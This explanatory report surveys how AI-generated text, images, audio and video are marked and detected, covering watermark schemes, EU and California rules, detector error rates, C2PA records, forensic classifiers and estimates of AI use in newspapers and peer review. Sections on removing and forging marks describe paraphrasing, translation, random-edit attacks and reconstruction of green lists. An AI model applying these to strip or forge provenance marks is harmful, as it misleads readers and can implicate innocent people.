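Aaronson's scheme, textGrain and the standard setting of SynthID-Text are all distortion-free, meaning that each token has the same probability as it would without the watermark, averaged over all possible keys. But a developer uses one key, which makes the answers to a repeated prompt more alike. The property may also hold for each token but not for the whole answer. Code and long chains of reasoning often repeat short runs of tokens, and each repeat produces the same keyed numbers, which links choices that should be independent. Developers can prevent this by using fresh random numbers whenever a run of tokens recurs.

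These schemes need entropy. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can get more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. There is almost no entropy to remove after "2 + 2 =", and forcing a different token would make the answer wrong. A page of proofs or code therefore carries a much weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

### Who marks text and who can check it

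European law has made text watermarking, once experimental, routine. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a later regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply. That transition period has ended, so the requirement now covers both old and new systems.

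The European Commission's AI Office also issued a voluntary Code of Practice, which accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to provide detection. Nemecek and colleagues report that about 190 organizations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had signed by the August deadline.

A machine-readable mark is different from a label that readers can see. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) says that a publisher can run a fully AI-written article without a label, while Claude's mark can end up in proofread text, which the Act exempts.

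Google was the first to deploy a text watermark, in 2024. OpenAI had built one by then but held it back. Its concerns included easy removal, false accusations at scale and the effect on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help. Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text in August 2026, and OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October.

| Developer | Text that carries the mark | Who can test for it |
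|---|---|---|
| Google (SynthID-Text) | Gemini's consumer products | No public tool tested Gemini's text as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic (a version of SynthID-Text) | Output of supported Claude models worldwide, with no way for users to turn it off | Approved regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups, plus some business customers checking their own output |
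| OpenAI (textGrain) | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, plus API output worldwide if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organizations, case by case |

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text in every region because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). In early December, the list of supported models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* went back to Claude Opus 3. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the output is. Google has published the SynthID-Text code, but people need Google's keys to check Gemini's text for the watermark.

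Teachers and ordinary readers still have no watermark detector to use unless their institution gets access. Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

Opening up the detectors would still leave the problem described in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026). If a hundred companies run the same open model and each marks its output with its own key, someone who wants to check a post has to use a hundred detectors. Using more detectors also raises the chance of a false positive. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, a human text has a 63% chance of at least one flag. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only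 about one human text in 10,000.

### How often detectors find the mark

OpenAI published some detection rates for textGrain at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and in about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". After OpenAI changed 25% of the words, the detection rate fell to 17%.

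Changing a quarter of the words removes most of the signal because textGrain's random-looking values depend on the four preceding tokens, as Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. Changing one token can therefore spoil the evidence at five positions. If a person changes 25% of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵ of the positions, or about 24%, keep their mark.

If a detector catches 80% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of other text, a positive result multiplies the odds that the text came from a marked OpenAI model by 80, and a negative result divides them by about five. If it catches only 17% at the same false positive rate, a positive result still multiplies the odds by 17, but a negative result barely changes them. So someone who suspects that a student edited an AI draft learns almost nothing from a negative result.

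Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied heavy editing in theory. They assume that a fraction n^(−p) of the positions in an n-token text keep their mark, and that the chance of the next token not being the language model's most likely one shrinks as n^(−q). For long texts, textGrain with a fixed number of columns is detectable only if p + q < 1/2, whereas Aaronson's scheme needs 2p + q < 1. With q = 0.2 and a text of 10,000 tokens, this means that very roughly 6% of the positions must keep their mark for textGrain and 2.5% for Aaronson's scheme. TextGrain is weaker because its table has few columns. An entropy budget doesn't have to reduce detectability this much, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy scheme that loses the same entropy and is detectable where textGrain isn't.

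Nemecek and colleagues ran the public SynthID-Text code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem. They generated every response with and without the watermark, then generated another unmarked response with a different random seed to see how much two unmarked responses differ.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages from both Gemma and Llama. At 400 tokens, it found the watermark in 59% of Gemma's passages and 56% of Llama's. On code, the AUCs were only 0.55 and 0.57, close to guessing. Low entropy was one reason, as 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The samples were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

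The effects on quality were small. Perplexity on prose changed by 0.3%, and an AI judge had almost no preference between marked and unmarked answers. For code, 61.8% of Gemma's marked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of its unmarked ones. Watermarking lowered Llama's pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but statistically significant loss. This experiment suggests that watermarking fails to leave a mark on code more often than it damages the code, though users had complained that it would ruin Claude's code.

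Other tests found much higher detection rates. Sander and colleagues compared several schemes on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1% and with equally varied output. SynthID-Text and textGrain each reached 89%, and Meta's own TextSeal2 reached 91%. With speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or replace, SynthID-Text fell to 50% and textGrain to 67%, while TextSeal2 stayed at 89%. OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding raised textGrain to 84%, but the large model then accepted fewer drafted tokens. Meta's researchers have an interest in this ranking. Even so, detection rates for the same watermark ranged from 39% to 89% across tests, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model and settings used.

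### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic says that its watermark has no practical effect on quality and carries no information about users. Nemecek and colleagues sorted claims like these by what it would take to test them. Outsiders can check the company's claim that Claude's text has no hidden characters, and so far the checks support it. To test the claim about quality, they would need matched outputs from Claude with the watermark on and off, which Anthropic hasn't released. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in user ratings, but it ran the test itself and published only totals.

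Outsiders cannot check the claim that the watermark does not identify users. The published method puts no user information in the text, but a company could give each customer a different key and then identify the source of a text by seeing which key matches. The text would look the same either way, so only an audit of the company's keys could show whether it does this.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer switches the watermark off for predictable text. Anthropic says that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one word will do. That could mean that Anthropic deliberately turns it off, or that it has no effect because there are no alternative words. The distinction matters for code, which is often predictable but falls under the same legal duty as prose.

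### When the promised error rate fails

The z-score above assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others. But "the" often follows "of", so if the developer's key makes "the" green after "of", almost every English text gains some extra green tokens. Under another key, the same texts lose some. The false-positive rate can therefore average exactly 1% across keys but be several times higher for the key in use.

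Dao and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a company that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10% of human texts for as long as it uses that key.

They tested this with 1,000 random keys per scheme on 12 collections of text, most with 10,000 passages each. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection when the stated rate was 1%. About 10% of keys for the green list and for Aaronson's scheme were bad on ordinary web text. Schemes that use four preceding tokens did much better, because any particular run of four tokens is rare, but they still had some bad keys on code, where licence notices and templates repeat long phrases. Using more preceding tokens also makes a watermark easier to remove by editing.

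A common remedy is to calibrate the detector's threshold on a sample of human text, which works if later texts resemble the sample. The main detector in Google's published work needs calibration because it scores texts with a trained statistical model, and no formula gives the distribution of those scores for unwatermarked text. When Dao and colleagues calibrated it on web pages, they found no bad keys on similar web pages. With the same calibration, all 1,000 keys were bad on Python code, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples.

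The table gives results for the worst collection for each scheme, along with detection rates on 1,000-token texts.

| Scheme | Bad keys, threshold from formula | Bad keys, calibrated on web text | Marks found at 1% threshold | Marks found at 0.0025% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 14.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 14.7% | 25.9% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, average score | 5.1% | 6.3% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
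| SynthID-Text, trained detector | no formula | 100% | 100% (calibrated) | not applicable |
| textGrain, rebuilt | 4.5% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The two SynthID-Text rows use the same watermark, so the failure on code comes from the trained detector. Using a simple average of the token values avoids this failure but detects fewer watermarks.

The last column shows the fix that Dao and colleagues propose. To promise a false-positive rate of α, the developer runs the detector at a threshold of α²/4, which is 0.0025% when α is 1%. The reasoning takes two steps:

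1. At that threshold the false-positive rate, averaged over keys, is at most α²/4.
2. If more than a share α/2 of keys had a rate above α/2, the average would have to exceed α/2 × α/2 = α²/4. So at most a share α/2 of keys can be that bad.

The chance of drawing a bad key and the chance of a false flag under a good one then add up to at most α. The proof requires only that the average over keys is right, whatever the texts look like, so it still holds when their subject changes. With the stricter threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys for any scheme they could apply it to. The threshold doesn't work for the trained SynthID-Text detector, whose only guarantee depends on texts resembling the calibration sample.

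The stricter threshold mainly makes watermarks harder to detect in short texts. In the green-list example, where 40% of the tokens are green, a text needs about 45 tokens to pass the 1% threshold and about 137 to pass the stricter one. A developer could instead test its own key on the kinds of text it expects, but outsiders can't do that themselves.

Image watermarks have the same weakness. Dao and colleagues tested three schemes on photographs, chest X-rays, web page screenshots and other images. After calibration on ordinary photographs, the share of bad keys on the worst collection rose from 4.8% to 40.1% for Tree-Ring, from 11.9% to 26.4% for Stable Signature and from 4.3% to 11.7% for VideoSeal. The stricter threshold again eliminated the bad keys, and the detectors still found at least 99.9% of the watermarks.

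These results don't give the error rates of the detectors companies use. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from the company's technical report. They suspect the deployed SynthID-Text detector is the trained one but can't confirm it. Google or Anthropic may also calibrate their detectors separately on code. Until the companies publish error rates by type of text, a positive result on code warrants particular caution.

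### Removing a mark

Light editing of a long text usually leaves enough marked tokens to detect the watermark. In the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, paraphrasing by a second model greatly weakens the mark, and translation with another tool destroys it. A removal tool for Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although its makers had published no evidence that it worked.

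People who run an open model on their own computers can avoid the watermark more easily. SynthID-Text and the other schemes above add it when the model chooses each token, so the user can leave that step out. Researchers have tried to prevent this by building the watermark into the model's weights.

There is also a theoretical argument that no watermark can be both harmless to quality and impossible to remove. An attacker can make small random changes to a marked text, keeping each change only if the text remains as good. After enough rounds, the text is in effect a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt. It no longer depends on the key, so the detector flags it no more often than unmarked text.

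The argument assumes an attacker who can judge quality reliably and get from one good answer to nearly any other through small changes. It doesn't show that the attack takes few resources. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proves that a mark in the weights can't be removed, assuming limits on what the attacker knows about high-quality text. In tests on two older models, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only after text quality had fallen to zero out of 100. The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. An attacker who already has a good unmarked model is closer to the one in the first argument, but could also just use that model to write the text.

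### Forging a mark

An attacker can also forge a watermark to make a text look as though a particular model wrote it. If the green list depends only on the preceding token, the attacker can collect a large amount of watermarked text, see which words follow a given token, such as "the", unusually often, and gradually reconstruct the lists. Lists that depend on more tokens are harder to reconstruct, but they make the watermark easier to remove.

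A forger may be able to produce marked text without stealing anything. A mark that survives light editing also survives adding the word "not", so someone could reverse a statement in a marked answer and present the result as the model's own. Asking Claude to translate a forged document would also put a genuine mark on the translation.

Secret keys make forgery harder, but they leave the developer in control of every test. Some schemes therefore use a public key that lets anyone check for a mark without being able to make one. TextSeal2 can combine a published key with a private one. Anyone can run a weaker test with the published key, while the developer uses the private key for a stronger test that exposes tampering.

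### What a mark shows about authorship

A detected mark is evidence that the model chose many of the words, not that it wrote the piece. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves and have Claude clean it up, translate it or format it. The result could carry Claude's mark. The mark's strength depends on how many words Claude was free to choose. Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect a mark. In a translation Claude chooses every word, so the mark can be as strong as in an essay it wrote from scratch.

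A watermark detector's false-positive rate applies only to text that the watermarked model never touched. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for human drafts edited by a model. A school that lets students polish their own essays with AI needs those figures most.

Watermarks avoid one cause of unfair accusations. The detector checks for a pattern set by a key and ignores style, so plain vocabulary alone shouldn't make a non-native writer's own essay look machine-made. But non-native writers who use AI to correct or translate their work will have more watermarked text than their classmates. Detection also varies by language.

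The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, or someone may have reworded it or used a different company's model. A positive result is hard to contest. Only the provider can run the test, as *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's note, points out, so nobody can confirm the result independently. A student accused over a watermark couldn't try another detector, as they could with a post-hoc detector's score, and would have to ask the company that built the detector to check its own result or turn to drafts and keystroke records.

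## Signed records, watermarks and forensic classifiers for images, audio and video

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded high street and posts it on social media as news. OpenAI attaches a provenance record, a signed statement of the file's origin, and embeds an invisible watermark in the pixels. A platform may read either mark and show a label. If neither survives, a viewer can run a forensic classifier, the counterpart of a post-hoc text detector, which looks for traces that image generators leave. The provenance record holds the most information but is the easiest to lose, while the watermark holds less but lasts longer. The classifier works without OpenAI's cooperation but makes far more mistakes.

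### The signed record

The record follows a standard called Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include AI developers, camera makers and news organizations. C2PA (2025) describes its parts. The software that makes the image creates the record in three steps:

1. It writes "assertions", which are statements about the file. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited".
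2. It computes a hash of the image, a short number that changes if the image data change, and stores it as another assertion. C2PA calls this the "hard binding".
3. It ties the assertions together in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the signer.

The software can also add a time stamp from an outside authority, so the signature stays valid after the certificate expires. If the image builds on earlier files, the record can list them as "ingredients".

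Under C2PA's specification, checking software finds the newest record and checks its signature and time stamp. It looks up whether the issuer has revoked the certificate and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. It also checks the assertions and ingredients, and finally recomputes the image's hash. If anyone has changed the image since the signing, the new hash doesn't match the one in the record and the check fails.

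Passing a C2PA signature check shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular statement about exactly that file. C2PA doesn't guarantee that the statement is true, so how much to trust it depends on the signer. OpenAI has little reason to sign a false statement that its own tools made an image, so that record is strong evidence. A camera's signature is weaker evidence that a photograph shows a real scene, because a camera pointed at a screen would also sign its photograph of a fake image.

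Cameras can also sign images they didn't take. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack exploited a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the picture. It failed when Horshack turned on the revocation check.

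### From upload to label

The hash that exposes tampering also makes the record easy to break. Resizing or recompressing the flood picture changes its data, so the old hash no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file with no record. The person sharing the picture may not intend either result. The Decoder found that using a browser's ordinary "Save as" command on a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, produced a copy without the record.

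Platforms also remove records. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms in October 2025, all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

A platform can still read the record before discarding it and show a label instead. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested whether platforms show such labels. In October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of Indicator's 516 posts. In March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

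IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that many of the failures came from mismatched metadata. OpenAI and Google put the AI disclosure inside a C2PA record, while Meta puts it in an older photo metadata field. LinkedIn reads the C2PA record, and Instagram apparently reads only the older field. Pinterest reads both but couldn't handle Google's more complex C2PA records. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, so the flood picture would probably have received a label on those platforms but not on Instagram. A missing label may mean only that the generator and the platform use different formats.

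C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository. Software can find the copy through an identifier in a watermark, or through a fingerprint, which is a summary of the image's content that survives small changes. Fingerprints match near-duplicates as well as true copies, so C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches.

### A watermark in the pixels

OpenAI's images carry SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI adopted in May 2026. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain how it works. It uses two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark to a finished picture and a decoder that looks for it. Google trains them together:

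1. The encoder changes an image slightly.
2. The training software distorts marked and unmarked images in everyday ways, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing them.
3. The decoder scores each image.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the scores of marked and unmarked images move further apart.

In symbols, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimize the average of

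ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is an image, τ a random distortion, ℓ a penalty for wrong answers, and d the visible difference between the original and the marked copy. A larger ε gives a stronger mark that people may notice. During development, Google's team looked at marked and unmarked copies side by side and aimed to do little better than chance at telling them apart.

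The networks learn the pattern themselves, so no formula gives the null distribution, as one does for the green list in text. Gowal and colleagues measure it instead. They score n unmarked images and compute, for a new image,

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector reports a mark if p is at or below the chosen false-positive rate. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 unmarked images for calibration. The rate is guaranteed only if new images resemble the calibration images. This condition failed when researchers tried calibrated watermark detectors on unfamiliar kinds of content. A second p-value, computed from marked images, lets the detector abstain in unclear cases.

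An image can hold a stronger watermark than text because it has far more entropy, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and many of them can shift slightly without anyone noticing. A 400-token text offers 400 choices, and grammar or meaning settles many of those. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners hides a 136-bit message in a 512 by 512 image, which is enough to identify the generator or the customer. There are nearly 5,800 colour values for each bit, so the message can survive considerable damage. Logos and almost uniform images have less room for a watermark, and a developer may choose to leave them unmarked.

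In Google's own tests across 30 everyday distortions, this version beat the other watermarks on both detection and visible quality. But EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's detector missed a Google AI image in a photo of a screen. It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector, which looks for a different watermark, missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

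Deliberate attacks do more damage. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites research in which attacks such as rebuilding the content with another model erased up to 99% of the signal, and other work that forged marks on genuine material. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks harder. Because a forged mark could discredit a real photograph, they suggest also checking that the image matches a stored fingerprint of something the generator produced.

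### Checking a file yourself

Ordinary viewers can check images for these marks, which they mostly can't do with text. OpenAI's public tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and checks for C2PA records and SynthID. Google lets people check a file by uploading it to its Gemini chatbot. Meta and TikTok released their own checkers in the summer of 2026. Each company's watermark check mainly covers output from its own tools, and OpenAI warns that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out that another company's model made the file. Chatbots without access to a proper checker are unreliable. For example, GPT-5.2 told The Decoder that a clip had no Content Credentials when it did.

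California law has required large providers to offer a public detector since August 2026, when the EU's marking duty also took effect. That month Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked at 13 providers and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own generator.

Anyone who runs an open-weight image generator on their own computer can avoid these tools. If the flood picture came from a generator that adds no marks, none of them would find anything. A positive result from OpenAI's checker is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's tools made or edited the file, but a negative result is very weak evidence that they didn't. Susser and colleagues note that a missing record could count as suspicious only if honest people signed their real pictures and platforms preserved the signatures.

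### Forensic classifiers

Forensic classifiers detect AI-generated images from the picture itself. Some detect patterns that appear when a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size. Others are simple classifiers trained on features from a large general-purpose image model. A third kind rebuilds the picture with a generator and measures how closely the copy matches. All of them can fail when a new generator leaves different traces.

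Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on this material, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). A nearly perfect detector that lost half its AUC would perform at about chance.

Newer detectors still have the problem. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, found through news reports and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers accepted a fake only with evidence about that particular image, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph.

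| Detectors | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten purely visual detectors, average | 28% | 12% |
| Six language models specialized in image forensics, average | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models, average | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best overall | 60% | 2% |

Results on older tests can be misleading. The visual detector PE-518 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fake and on real images) of 95% across eight earlier collections but 61% on this one, where it caught only 23% of the AI images. A pass from PE-518 is therefore very weak evidence that AI was not involved. A pass from Gemini is stronger evidence, but it still only divides the odds of AI involvement by about 2.5, while a flag from Gemini multiplies them by about 38.

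General-purpose models did best partly because they used more than the pixels. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing as one reason that the sign had survived the wildfire. When the researchers cropped captions and other surrounding material out of 126 of the AI images, these models' average true-positive rate on those images fell by 13 percentage points, while the visual detectors' rose by 5. A model's training doesn't cover later events, so it may do worse on breaking news. Some models may also have seen the circulating fakes in training.

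Small edits were even harder to detect. In one case, AI had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edit. In 17 of the 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both versions.

Detectors can also flag real images as AI-generated far more often than advertised. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on about 9,000 real smartphone photographs. Eleven were published detectors, and one was their own variant of another. The detector UnivFD wrongly flagged 0.2% of the photographs when its threshold was fitted to images from an older type of generator, and 39% when it was fitted to modern AI images. With the modern threshold, false alarm rates across the twelve detectors ranged from 17% to 91%.

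The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it made both kinds of error equally often on a modern test set, where no detector had an AUC above 0.624. At that AUC, equal error rates are around 40%, so a result like UnivFD's mostly reflects the detector's poor ability to tell real images from generated ones. Error rates near 90% suggest that phone photographs confuse some detectors further. Phones increasingly use neural networks to merge exposures and remove noise, which may leave traces like a generator's. Almost none of the photographs came from phones released since 2021, so the effect of the newest phones is unknown.

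AI-generated video is also hard to detect. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI videos of crisis events, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of matching real clips. Flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught 5% of the AI videos. On average, the detectors caught 6.0% to 7.5% of the videos from each open-source generator and 2.8% to 6.4% from each closed one.

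### Synthetic voices

People now use cloned voices for telephone scams and impersonation, and detectors seem to detect AI audio better than AI pictures. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots, seven of which could check audio. Two commercial tools, Sensity and Resemble.ai, did best, identifying AI voices and music with high confidence even after heavy alteration and also recognizing the real voices. The newspaper published verdicts instead of error rates, so its test can't show how often these tools would mistake a real caller's voice for an AI one.

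Voice detectors analyze the sound of a recording, not the words. When a reporter read an AI-written text aloud, the detectors correctly classified the recording as real.

Audio can also carry a watermark. OpenAI has put SynthID in supported audio since 31 July 2026, and its public tool can check for it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The tool helps with recordings that someone can upload, but it does little for someone judging a live phone call, or when a scammer uses a voice model that adds no watermark. Some detection companies sell live analysis to businesses worried about fake executives on video calls.

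### Real footage called fake

After the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, rumours spread that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. When he gave a televised briefing on 12 March, social media users pointed to a screenshot in which one hand seemed to have six fingers, PolitiFact reported. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of the palm. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, X's chatbot Grok nevertheless told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

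Netanyahu then posted an authentic video from a café. Users ran it through Hive, a commercial detector, and shared the result, which rated the video "likely to be AI-Generated" at 96.9%. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, suggest that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and triggered the flag.

Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, also gave five detectors 15 authentic photographs related to the war. The tools wrongly called them AI-generated in 10 of the 75 checks. ScamAI made six of those mistakes and Hive made none. But with only 15 photographs tested, Hive's true false-positive rate could still be almost one in five, and Hive had already failed on the café video.

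The tools also differed in what they treated as AI-generated. When NewsGuard used AI to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds of the same photographs, individual tools flagged between 27% and 93% of them. Hive and Sightengine, the two with no false alarms on the untouched photographs, were the worst at detecting edits that changed a picture's meaning. Sightengine caught five of 15. At least one tool's result differed from the others' on 35 of the 45 images, so anyone who wants to dismiss a real photograph has a fair chance of finding a detector that labels it fake.

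In the café case, the best evidence came from outside the file. Reuters reported that the café had confirmed the visit and shared photographs and surveillance footage from that day, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026). Users continued to point to supposed visual irregularities.

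## Detecting AI use across many documents, decisions and actions

A detector that is too unreliable to justify accusing one student can still measure how common AI writing is across a school, because anyone who knows its error rates can correct for them. AI use is harder to detect in decisions and actions, since a chess move or a rejected insurance claim contains no prose to examine. Investigators look for patterns across many cases, such as choices that match a machine's too often or claim reviews that end too quickly.

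### Correcting a count of flags

The flags in a collection come from AI texts that the detector caught and human texts that it wrongly flagged:

flag rate = share × true-positive rate + (1 − share) × false-positive rate,

where "share" is the true share of AI texts. Solving for it gives

share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% true-positive rate flags 12% of texts, the estimated share of AI-written texts is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 12.4%. With 10,000 texts, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points either way. Using the wrong error rates can shift the estimate much further, and collecting more texts doesn't correct this. The share would be 8.2% if the false-positive rate on these texts were actually 5%, or 18.6% if instead the true-positive rate were 60%.

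Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them AI-generated or mixed. Two of the researchers work for Pangram, but Jabarian and Imas had independently measured its false-positive rate on news at about 0.1%. False positives can therefore explain very little of the 9.1%, and even a 1% rate would leave about 8%.

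As a check, the researchers ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. It gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labeled human, but to only 78.4% of those Pangram had labeled AI. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of it, which is close to Pangram's share even though the two detectors label many individual articles differently.

Comparisons between groups need more care, because error rates can differ between them. Pangram flagged 31% of the non-English articles and 8% of the English ones. To check whether machine translation had caused the extra flags, Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again. Translation hid AI use far more often than it caused false flags.

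The correction also assumes that every AI text is equally easy to detect, which fails when people and AI write a text together. The position-paper track of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) divided each submission into passages and ran Pangram on each one. Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages in 42.7% of papers when passages were 250 to 350 words long, but in only 12.7% of papers when they were about 100 words long.

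The organizers also tested ten papers that ChatGPT had written. All ten passed the 90% mark with long passages, and seven did with short ones. Correcting for those catch rates gives conflicting estimates of about 43% and 18%. Many submissions were probably written partly by people, unlike the ten test papers, so neither catch rate applies to them. The conference based its penalties on the shorter passages. It rejected 178 papers and asked for evidence, such as a version history, that another 123 had followed the rules.

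### Estimating AI use from word counts

Researchers can also skip the verdicts on individual texts. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share of AI text in peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge each other's papers:

1. They collected reviews that people had certainly written, and had a language model review papers under the same instructions.
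2. They measured how often each adjective appeared in the human sentences and in the AI sentences.
3. For each sentence x in the new reviews, they used those frequencies to compute P(x), the probability of its adjectives in human writing, and Q(x), their probability in AI writing.
4. They found the share α that best explained all the sentences together, by maximizing

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)].

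With a single word, this method reduces to the flag formula. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 2.8% of the new ones. The word is then a crude detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 10%, so the estimated share of AI sentences is (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 20%. Using all the adjectives makes the estimate much steadier.

Using this method, Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, another AI conference, and 16.9% of those for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the Nature journals. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classed about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. Emi co-founded Pangram and so has a stake in the result, but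 the company also ran an appropriate check for false positives. It tested the detector on reviews from 2022 and found none that it classed as fully AI-generated.

The mixture method's weak point is Q, which depends on the prompts and models the researchers choose. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two teams that studied the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 35% and 18%. The estimate also depends on the human baseline. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares estimates from one pooled baseline with those from separate baselines for each country and field. It includes a placebo test on papers from 2021, where any apparent use of ChatGPT must be an error.

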